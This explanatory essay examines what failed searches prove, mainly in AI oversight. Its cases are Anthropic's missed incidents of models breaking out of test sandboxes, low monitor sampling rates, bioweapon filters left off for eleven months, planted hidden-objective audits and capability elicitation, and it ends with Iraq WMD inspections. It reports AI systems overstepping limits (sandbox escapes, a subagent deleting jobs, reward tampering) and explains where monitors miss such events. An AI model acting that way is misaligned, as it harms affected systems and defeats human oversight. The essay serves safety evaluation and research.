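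Even the 47% lower bound is too high, because the four incidents were not independent. All four happened in exercises from the same supplier, where the same kind of mistake had left internet access open. Each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the transcripts probably contained many outside addresses. A scan that caught one incident would very likely catch the others. If the four count as a single case, the lower bound falls to 5%.

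The people who designed the scan also knew about the four incidents. If it had missed one, they would presumably have fixed it and run it again before publishing. Finding all four therefore confirms that the scan was not broken, but it is a poor measure of how well the scan finds incidents its designers did not have in mind.

These four incidents are also a biased sample, because earlier searches had already found them. Incidents that are hard to recognise are missing from the test because nobody has recognised them, so the test shows little about whether the search would catch them.

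An outside investigator could examine these weak points. METR signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Access to more transcripts matters because the July search failed in choosing which ones to look at, and an investigator given only the 141,006 runs could have read them all and still missed the January incident.

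On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which does not report the results of that investigation. The review assessed one part of the August risk report, using only Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. A review of this kind can find flaws in an argument, but it does not search the records again.

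### Why routine monitoring had not found them

Anthropic already monitored its models before July. The company has argued that this monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had not noticed three break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look back, and asked how sure it could be that it would notice the next one. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, similarly objected in a letter of 2 September that nothing in Anthropic's response to its questions suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

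Anthropic largely conceded the point. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts afterward. The commentary on the August risk report lists the sampling rates for Anthropic's internal traffic, which varied widely. The last column below shows how many separate harmful events it would take for the monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one, assuming it samples events independently.

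| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Events needed for a 95% chance of reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other extended reasoning that involves tools | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 14,978 |

Sampling at 0.2% is a reasonable way to discover that a model misbehaves often, but it is very unlikely to catch something terrible that a model does only once. The commentary places the cybersecurity incidents in the 0.2% tier, although Anthropic's August post gives no rate. If the commentary is right and the monitor sampled whole runs, it had a 1.4% chance of reading at least one of the seven runs that made up the four incidents.

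A monitor that samples individual actions is more likely to read some part of a long run. If a run contains 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being sampled, there is an 86% chance that the monitor reads at least one. That helps only if a single action looks suspicious by itself, and an attack made of many ordinary-looking steps may contain no such action.

A search of the right record can still miss an incident. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The classifiers that ship with Fable 5, which automatically filter dangerous requests and answers, would have blocked all three original incidents. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

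Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real when researchers showed them the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the surrounding reasoning. A reviewer who sees everything the model wrote can repeat the model's mistakes. A search might catch more if a second reviewer saw only the model's actions and the outputs it received.

People who review results at the end of the process can also miss real cases. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These dismissals lowered the last factor in the formula at the start of this section, but not the first two.

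Monitoring also cannot sample activity that isn't logged. The same commentary describes an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, giving an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no record to confirm this. If the subagent had done something less conspicuous, the monitoring would have shown nothing unusual.

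Readers can spot gaps of this kind in a carefully worded statement if they read it closely. Anthropic's August post said that in tests the company ran inside its own sandbox tooling (software that seals off the test), it found no examples of a model breaking out to reach forbidden systems. This qualification excludes environments run by outside partners, where all four incidents happened.

### Eleven months without the biological-weapons filters

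Anthropic runs classifiers that block conversations that might help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not screen out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

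A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. For eleven months, anyone who checked the log for dangerous contractor conversations would have found none, whatever the contractors were typing, so the likelihood ratio of that null result was exactly 1.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both legitimate and harmful uses,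 but no clearly concerning misuse.

This review had good coverage of the conversations that Anthropic still held. Its detection rate depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 flagged dangerous conversations, because staff would not have read any that it missed. The Next Web describes staff reading flagged transcripts and red-teaming transcripts, but mentions no sample of ordinary conversations that Sonnet 5 had not flagged.

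Such a random sample could have shown that misuse was uncommon, but Anthropic needed to know whether it had happened at all. If staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing wrong, the 3/n rule would put the share of dangerous ones at no more than 0.1%, which is still up to 133,000 exchanges. To lower that limit to 100 exchanges, they would have had to read about 4 million.

Anthropic could use the red-teaming transcripts to estimate Sonnet 5's detection rate. Contractors produced them by deliberately asking for harmful things, so they resemble cases planted to test the search. Anthropic would need to count the red-teaming conversations that contained dangerous biological requests, then divide the 378 transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged by that total. The estimate would probably be too high for real attackers, who have reason to phrase requests more carefully than contractors trying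 to provoke the model.

Malicious use could also have been hidden among red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have suited their purpose. That person's transcripts would look much like a colleague's. If staff picked the 30 transcripts they read at random from the 378 that Sonnet 5 flagged, and could recognise malice perfectly, the 378 could have included as many as 34 malicious transcripts and staff would still have had a better than 5% chance of seeing none of them.

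Anthropic thinks the gap did little harm mainly because building a weapon would take sustained help over weeks, and most of the conversations were short. Sustained help would also give Sonnet 5 more chances to detect the misuse. If it had only a 10% chance of flagging each dangerous conversation, and the chances were independent, it would flag at least one of 50 such conversations 99.5% of the time. The chances might not be independent, since someone who has found an innocent-sounding way to ask will probably use it again. Mowshowitz disputes the premise that an attacker would need sustained help. He argues that an attacker may be stuck on one particular problem, and a single answer could then make a large difference.

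Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it still revised an earlier rating. In its February 2026 risk report, it had rated the risk from its models' help with known chemical and biological weapons "very low". In August it said the risk in February had been "low", although it had discovered no misuse in between. For the February rating, Anthropic had assumed that the classifiers covered the traffic that mattered, and it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The gap was still open when Anthropic published that rating, so the evidence for "very low" was weaker than the company had believed.

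Correcting the old rating is more informative than raising only the new one. The rating changed because Anthropic had learned something about the earlier period, and by August the classifiers had been restored to the contractor traffic. A reader who saw only "very low" in February and "low" in August might think that the models had become more dangerous or the safeguards worse.

The discovery should also make readers trust other claims about coverage less. Anthropic wrote that it now saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If a company's safeguards can fail across 133 million exchanges for eleven months without anyone noticing, its belief that its other safeguards are working is weaker evidence than before.

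### Measuring a search with planted cases

A software team that finds 20 faults in a program faces the same difficulty, because it does not know whether 2 or 200 remain. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed fault seeding. One person inserts known faults into the program, and testers look for faults of every kind without knowing where the seeded ones are. If they find 40 of 50 seeded faults, their detection rate is about 80%. If they also find 20 natural faults, the program probably started with about 25, and about 5 remain.

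The calculation assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as seeded ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared faults that programmers had made by accident with faults inserted by hand, and found the inserted ones harder to detect. Faults generated by a program that made small changes to the code were closer to the real ones in difficulty. Planted cases can therefore make a search look better or worse than it is.

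Anthropic could have used the method on its transcripts. Someone outside the search team would write fictional incidents, file them among the real records and keep a sealed list of them so that nobody mistook them for real break-ins. The table shows what the team could conclude if it found every fictional incident. The last column is for a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that one more real incident existed, and it assumes the detection rate equals the lower bound.

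| Planted cases, all found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate | Belief that an incident remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 74% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 86% | 3.4% |
| 59 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.2% |

Fifty-nine transcripts would be a tiny addition to 481 million, and would have told readers far more than the four old incidents did.

Where the test cases are planted matters as much as how many there are. If the person planting them had put all 59 into the 141,006 transcripts of the July search, the team might have found every one and still not discovered the gap in coverage that made them miss the fourth incident. To measure coverage, she has to file the cases the way real transcripts arrive, from every kind of test and every supplier, before anyone decides which records to search. The cases should also vary, because 59 copies of the PyPI attack would be more like one test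 than 59.

Another way to test a search is to invite someone to defeat it. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to the commentary on the August risk report, the staff member found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This kind of exercise identifies specific weaknesses, which planted cases may not, but it does not produce a detection rate that readers could use in a calculation.

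### Planting flaws in a model

Researchers can also plant a flaw in the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden aim and then asked teams to find it. The researchers first taught the model about errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had picked up a general aim of pleasing the reward model.

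Four teams looked for anything concerning in the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the training data and using tools that identify concepts inside the model. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

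Three successes out of three give a lower bound of 37% on the detection rate with full access, and strictly it applies only to this one flaw. The difference in access may be the more useful finding. When a developer says that auditors found no hidden aims, a reader should ask whether the auditors could inspect the weights and training data or only talk to the model.

Human audits are too slow to repeat hundreds of times, so later researchers built AI agents to do them. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could find the same hidden aim. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the results of many attempts. If a real audit had those detection rates and no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion to 18% at the first rate and to 13% at the second. The detection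 rates are for 2025 models, and stronger auditors may do considerably better.

A single planted flaw can't show how an auditor performs on flaws in general, so *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models do not confess when asked directly. Auditors' success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been implanted. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to catch than models trained on examples of it, and extra training against confessing made the task harder still. Several tools that worked well in isolation did not help an agent running a whole audit.

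This makes it difficult to apply any one detection rate to a real model. If two ways of implanting the same behaviour lead to different detection rates, a behaviour that nobody implanted could have yet another rate. Auditors in these exercises also usually know there is something to find, so they may search harder than they would on an ordinary model.

The incidents of 2026 tested Anthropic's audits on flaws that no team had trained into the models, and the auditors did badly. Anthropic identified two such flaws: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Earlier system cards had reported milder forms of both, but the audits before release gave no warning that either was this severe. Both were tendencies that became dangerous in a particular situation, rather than secret aims that an auditor could uncover. That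 situation was an exercise with mixed signs of being real and no solution within its limits, and Anthropic had never tested it.

One of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to planting a natural flaw. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, as might happen by accident if quality control failed. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none behaved as badly. Their better results carry some weight because the researchers had shown that the simulations could expose a bad model, though with only one example.

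Anthropic also rebuilt the situation behind the PyPI attack as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The flaw is easy to detect now that Anthropic knows which situation to create. Anthropic has added a test of this kind to its pre-release checks and thinks other gaps likely remain.

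## How well an AI model's abilities were drawn out

A capability test records what a model did for one group of testers with one set of tools. If the model breaks into a practice server and nobody had leaked it the answer, it has that ability, even if it fails later. If it fails the test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, stopped too soon or left out a tool it needed. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

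People who rely on a safety statement usually want an upper bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that testing cannot provide one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full abilities. Further training, better software around the model or a new way of prompting may let it succeed where it failed before. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

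Barnett and Thiergart allowed one exception in principle, for misuse. Attackers can use only the abilities they manage to draw out, so if testers are better at this than any attacker and still fail, attackers should fail too. The two thought testers in 2024 were far from meeting this condition. They saw no such exception for a model pursuing its own aims, because it might use abilities no human had discovered, or hide its abilities during tests.

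Their general claim that failed tests are not strong evidence of a missing ability is too broad, as is Kaur's similar claim. A failed test can be substantial evidence if the method would have drawn out the ability in most models that have it. It is hard to know whether a method is that good, but testers can improve it in several ways.

### What raises a score

Most released models decline dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in the results. If a model declines 40% of the questions and answers half of the rest correctly, it scores 30%, although it might score 50% if it tried them all. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards.

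Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for much of its testing on chemical and biological weapons. The finished model refused too often, but even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believed that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The helpful-only version was also an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic suspected that it had somewhat worse judgement and weaker ideas than the finished model. Those weaknesses were among the reasons Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace rare experts. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but wrote that the issue modestly reduced its confidence.

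Outside testers may have access only to the public version of a model. In June 2026, the deeplearning.ai article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On a software test called ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%, so a low score would have been little evidence of what Fable 5 could do.

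Poor tools and instructions can hide far more of a model's ability than refusals do. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, which tested whether models could exploit flaws in the way programs handle memory. Testers gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning and could not run the program. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tasks, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory. Meta concluded that the models it tested were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

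In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, repeated the tests with software that let models reason at length, browse the code, run scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check their answers. The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tasks, counting only the best attempt on each task.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
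|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The same GPT-4 Turbo model that Meta had scored at 5% reached 100%. More attempts alone would not have raised the score that far, because every success with Meta's prompt was partial and earned half marks. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with that prompt to level off around 0.50 however often they repeated it.

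The tools helped the smaller models less, apparently because the prompt left out the fact that there was a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added this fact in one sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

With Meta's prompt and a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored almost the same. With tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.01. A low score on the original test was almost as likely for a model that could do the tasks as for one that could not, so it was very weak evidence that a model lacked the ability.

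Meta may still have been right that the model was not dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought that models had to improve substantially before they could be much help to working security researchers. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the model was not dangerous but that Meta's reasoning was wrong.

Better tools can also inflate a score. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76, but some of the programs could be crashed easily in a way the test's designers had not intended. Once Glazunov and Brand removed that shortcut, the score fell to 0.55.

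### Attempts and computing time

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50, so one developer could report 5% and another 92% for the same model on the same task.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, reasoning that a model that passes 10% of the time could probably be improved easily. By June 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models a single attempt at such tasks.

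The 92% figure does not apply to every 5% score. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, and would still average 5% after fifty tries at each. Repeated tries also help only if the user can recognise a success. A hacker can see at once whether a program has crashed, and discard the failures. Someone who asks for 50 laboratory plans and cannot tell which one works still has a 5% chance of picking a good one, and trying them all could take years.

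Testers also limit how long a model can work, usually by capping its tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in 2026 that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. Some tasks took up to 50 million, and the newest models did better still with more than 100 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder reported a gain of around 22% on mathematical and academic questions, with budgets of up to 5 million.

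Barnett and Thiergart guessed that later models might depend less on special software. Even if they do, testers now need large token budgets to see what recent models can do, as UK AISI and Irregular found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

Anthropic used much smaller budgets in one of its biological tests of Mythos 5.1, which asked the model to design RNA sequences. The model had eight attempts, each with one million tokens and two hours of tool use. These limits made the comparison with human participants fair, since they had two to three hours. But a team with a serious project would spend longer than that. When Anthropic doubled the tokens, allowed 24 hours and supplied eight reports from an older model's attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Some of that gain may have come from the reports rather than the extra time.

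More computing time eventually stops helping. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns and a plateau among models from every release period it examined. If a tester keeps raising the computing budget until the score stops rising, they therefore have some reason to think a larger budget would add little.

Models level off at very different points, though. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and counted how many times each used a tool before succeeding. Most models gained little after about 50 uses, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. A limit of 100 uses would have been about right for most of the models but would have hidden part of what DeepSeek v4 Flash could do.

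A plateau is also specific to the way the test was run. GPT-4 Turbo's score was approaching a plateau near 0.50 with Meta's prompt, and a tester who saw the curve flatten there would have had no sign that a debugger could double the score.

Once a tester has completed a long run, publishing the whole curve of performance against budget takes little extra work. *Beyond Success Rate* calculated the results for smaller budgets by cutting completed runs off earlier. If the curve is still rising at the last point, readers will know the tester stopped too soon.

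### Light further training

Testers can also train the model a little more, which is called fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this on models that had been trained to show an ability only when given a password. Fine-tuning worked best of the methods the researchers tried for drawing out the ability without the password.

This partly addresses Barnett and Thiergart's objection. The password-locked models are positive controls of the kind Kaur described, because the researchers knew that the ability was there. But a password is an artificial way to hide an ability, and a method that draws out an ability hidden this way may work less well on one that is hidden for some other reason.

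Fine-tuning usually needs examples of good answers, and Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that testers cannot supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of. With enough examples, the training may teach the model something it could not do before. If attackers could do the same training, a statement about misuse has to cover what the model can do afterward. But if the statement is about the released model as it stands, tests run after the extra training may overstate its abilities.

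### The RE-Bench gap

RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks made by METR. A score of 0 matches the solution a model starts with, and 1 matches an expert's. In February 2025 Anthropic ran four of the tasks, slightly modified, and reported a score of 0.24 for its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21. Stein-Perlman noticed that METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older model on the same tasks.

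Anthropic measured an improvement of 0.03 from the old model to the new one, while the two groups of testers got results that differed by 0.30. Anyone who compared METR's figure for the old model with Anthropic's figure for the new one would have thought that the new model was much worse.

In its tests of this kind, Anthropic gave the model tools, studied its failures, rewrote the prompts to address them and experimented with external memory. It also warned that its RE-Bench scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic had drawn out the model's abilities less well than METR had, but accepted that there might be a good reason for the gap. Outsiders could not tell, because Anthropic had not explained the differences.

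These scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97 on a pass-or-fail version of the tasks. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.21 or 0.51 because the scoring is different.

### Elicitation protocols

If two groups of testers get such different results from one model, readers need to know what each group did. METR's guidelines (2024) separate spurious failures from real ones. A badly formatted answer, for example, may be poor evidence of whether the model could do the task. Testers first work on a set of practice tasks, where they find the main causes of failure, fix what they can and repeat. Then they run the actual test, where they may still repair spurious failures or count them as successes, but real failures still count as failures. The practice and test tasks should be separate because a team that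 adjusts its prompts to the test questions will overstate the model's ability.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* followed in 2025. Researchers who follow it set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and check that test answers have not leaked into the material they work with. They also fix egregious failures, try every prompting technique that might help and record the methods that did not work. A report that lists ten failed attempts to raise a score gives readers more reason to think the score is near the model's limit than a report that describes a single prompt.

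UK AISI cited research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. It also called elicitation "part science, part craft", so it is hard to write a rule that everyone can follow. NAAIMES's July 2026 best-practice document for evaluations left the special difficulties of testing AI agents to other guidance, including METR's. Two developers can therefore both say they elicited a model thoroughly after doing very different amounts of work.

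Reading transcripts of test runs helps show what went wrong. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes this as a check on the quality of the institute's own tests. A transcript may show that an agent gave up early or that a tool was broken, but it is less likely to show that the agent would have succeeded with a tool nobody thought to provide.

### From a lower bound to an upper one

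A developer that wants to claim more than "we could not get the model to do it" can limit the claim. It might say that nobody with less than $1 million and six months could use the model to carry out a certain attack before July 2027. To defend that claim, it could leave a safety margin below the dangerous level, put more effort into drawing out the model's abilities than the attackers it has in mind would, and set an expiry date for the claim.

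A safety margin allows for ability that the testers missed. In February 2025 Anthropic set a bar of 50% on 42 hard programming problems, as part of its check that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not automate research. The model scored 23%. But METR's RE-Bench score for the older model had been 2.4 times Anthropic's. If the programming test had understated the new model's ability by the same factor, the real figure would have been about 56%, over the bar. The tests were different, so the factor may not apply, but the margin was smaller than the gap between the two RE-Bench scores. To allow for a gap as large as Meta's, a factor of 20, Anthropic would have had to treat any score above 2.5% as a failure.

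Developers also test for weaker abilities that ought to appear before the dangerous ones, and expect these to give early warning. Barnett and Thiergart objected that the dangerous ability might arrive before the next scheduled test, or at the same time as the warning sign if both have the same cause. For example, a better elicitation method might unlock both in a model that people were already using.

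Safeguards can also provide a margin. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons experts, but still restricted its help with biology more tightly than it had for weaker models. It also chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cyberattack filters. These precautions may still prevent harm if a test has underestimated the model, provided they are working. On the contractor platforms, the biological filters had been off for eleven months. Anthropic acknowledged that wide margins also block legitimate users. In *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda drawn up by scientists from 11 countries, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) called for better measurement partly to reduce the need for large margins.

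Comparing testers with real attackers relies on the exception that Barnett and Thiergart allowed. Testers inside a company can have helpful-only models, fine-tuning and expert colleagues, while an outsider has the public product. The testers lose most of this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. They may also be unable to match a hostile state, whose resources are secret. Barnett and Thiergart thought such a state might find it easier to do the work without AI, unless the model exceeded human ability or made an attack much cheaper.

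Developers rarely give readers enough detail to compare their elicitation effort with what attackers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company's rule that its elicitation effort "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". It gave this part of the framework 75%, and asked what resources the company assumed attackers had and how much computing power the company used for fine-tuning.

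A tester can also spend more than an attacker in total but less on the task the attacker needs done. Suppose that each try at a task uses 100 million tokens and costs $1,000. A laboratory that gives a model ten tries at each of 200 tasks will spend $2 million. An attacker who needs only one of those tasks done can make fifty tries for $50,000. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the laboratory will miss the model's ability on that task about 60% of the time, while the attacker will fail about 8% of the time.

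Users differ in skill as well as money. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Some of that difference may come from how they used it. Anthropic's own science fellows said they needed their expertise to frame questions that produced useful answers. Because each rating reflects what one person managed to draw out, the highest credible rating is a better guide to the danger than the average. The best of many attackers may do better than anyone on a small panel.

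An expiry date allows for progress in tools after the test, much as an accountant's conclusion covers a stated period. Meta's finding about GPT-4 Turbo held for a few months at most. To choose a date, a developer must guess how fast elicitation will improve. The 23% programming score would reach 50% in about three and a half years if better tools raised it by a quarter each year, or in 13 months if they doubled it each year. Progress may also come all at once, as it did when Glazunov and Brand added their tools.

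When the date arrives, a company that runs the model on its own computers can test it again and tighten the safeguards. It cannot do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, so the original claim would have to hold as long as people keep copies. Even for a hosted model, a date alone protects poorly against a sudden improvement. The developer could also commit to retesting whenever outsiders get a much higher score than its own, as METR did with RE-Bench.

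## Searching for something that may be hidden

The searches described so far failed because they skipped a place, used weak tools or stopped too early. In a weapons inspection, whoever built a weapon may also be working to keep inspectors away from it.

Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 states, 200 of which have a secret weapons programme. Half of the 200 make little effort to hide it, and the inspectors find 90% of those programmes. The other half hide it well, and the inspectors find only 10%. The inspectors also wrongly report a programme in 5% of the states that have none.

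| | States | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly hidden programme | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Well-hidden programme | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| No programme | 800 | 40 | 760 |

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a programme, as if 200 of 1,000 such states had one, and inspectors find nothing there. If inspectors would report nothing in 860 of the 1,000 states, and 100 of those 860 have a programme, the reader's estimate should fall to 11.6%. It would have fallen to 2.6% if none of the 200 hid its programme well, and only to 19.1% if all of them did. Concealment makes the null result less informative, but the result still lowers the probability that the state has a programme.

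A failed search can nevertheless feel like confirmation that a programme exists. Half of the programmes were well hidden before the inspections, compared with 90% of those that remain undetected. The chance that a particular state has a well-hidden programme also rises slightly, from 10% to 10.5%. A reader can correctly conclude that if the state has a programme, it is probably hiding it well, and then mistakenly infer that it has one, even though the failed search made that less likely.

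If a finding would raise suspicion, a null result cannot also raise it. Of the 140 states the inspectors report, 100 have a programme, so a report raises suspicion from 20% to 71%. A null result lowers it to 11.6%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these two figures average to the original 20%. The same holds for any search, because a reader's starting belief is the average of the beliefs they expect to have afterwards. A reader who expects to become more suspicious whatever the inspectors find should already be more suspicious.

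Finding nothing is evidence of guilt only if the guilty are reported less often than the innocent, as with the fraudulent companies that keep tidier books. An analyst who treats the absence of a report as a sign of weapons therefore has to accept that a report would be a sign of innocence. If inspectors reported 2% of guilty states and 5% of innocent ones, for example, a report would lower the probability of guilt from 20% to 9%.

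Signs of concealment are themselves findings. If 60% of states with a programme obstruct inspectors and 20% of states without one do, obstruction has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that a state has a programme from 20% to 43%. The ratio would be closer to 1 if states without a programme obstructed inspectors more often, perhaps to protect unrelated military secrets.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2004

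In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. These judgments were all wrong, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), which came from an inquiry that President George W. Bush had ordered.

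The agencies had collected very little about the weapons programmes, so analysts started from Iraq's history of using chemical weapons, deceiving inspectors and failing to account for stocks it had once declared. The commission thought this history made it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons. But analysts came to presume this, and in effect began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have them. Some treated information that contradicted the presumption as evidence that Iraq was still hiding its programmes.

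They made this mistake with some aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought Iraq was buying the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. The analysts were right to give the denial little weight, since Iraq would have said the same thing either way. But that means the denial had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not have increased their suspicion.

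The tubes themselves were better evidence. They had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Suppose a state building centrifuges had a 20% chance of ordering tubes that exactly matched those in its rockets, while a state building rockets would almost certainly order them. An analyst who thought the two explanations equally likely should then have lowered the probability of centrifuges from 50% to about 17%. Analysts effectively set the match aside by asking only whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge.

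The agencies had described what they didn't know more carefully in 1997. They reported no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and estimated that it would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon. They also wrote that they could not be certain whether that period had already begun.

Nearly all the information on mobile facilities for the biological programme came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A claim about mobile facilities is hard to refute, since an empty building may only mean the equipment has moved. CIA analysts gave Curveball too much weight partly because his account fitted what they already believed. The commission also found that daily intelligence reports could look like mounting confirmation when they all came from the same source.

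UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said they had found no evidence so far of banned mobile or underground facilities. He also said that questions about Iraq's old stocks remained and would take months to resolve. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

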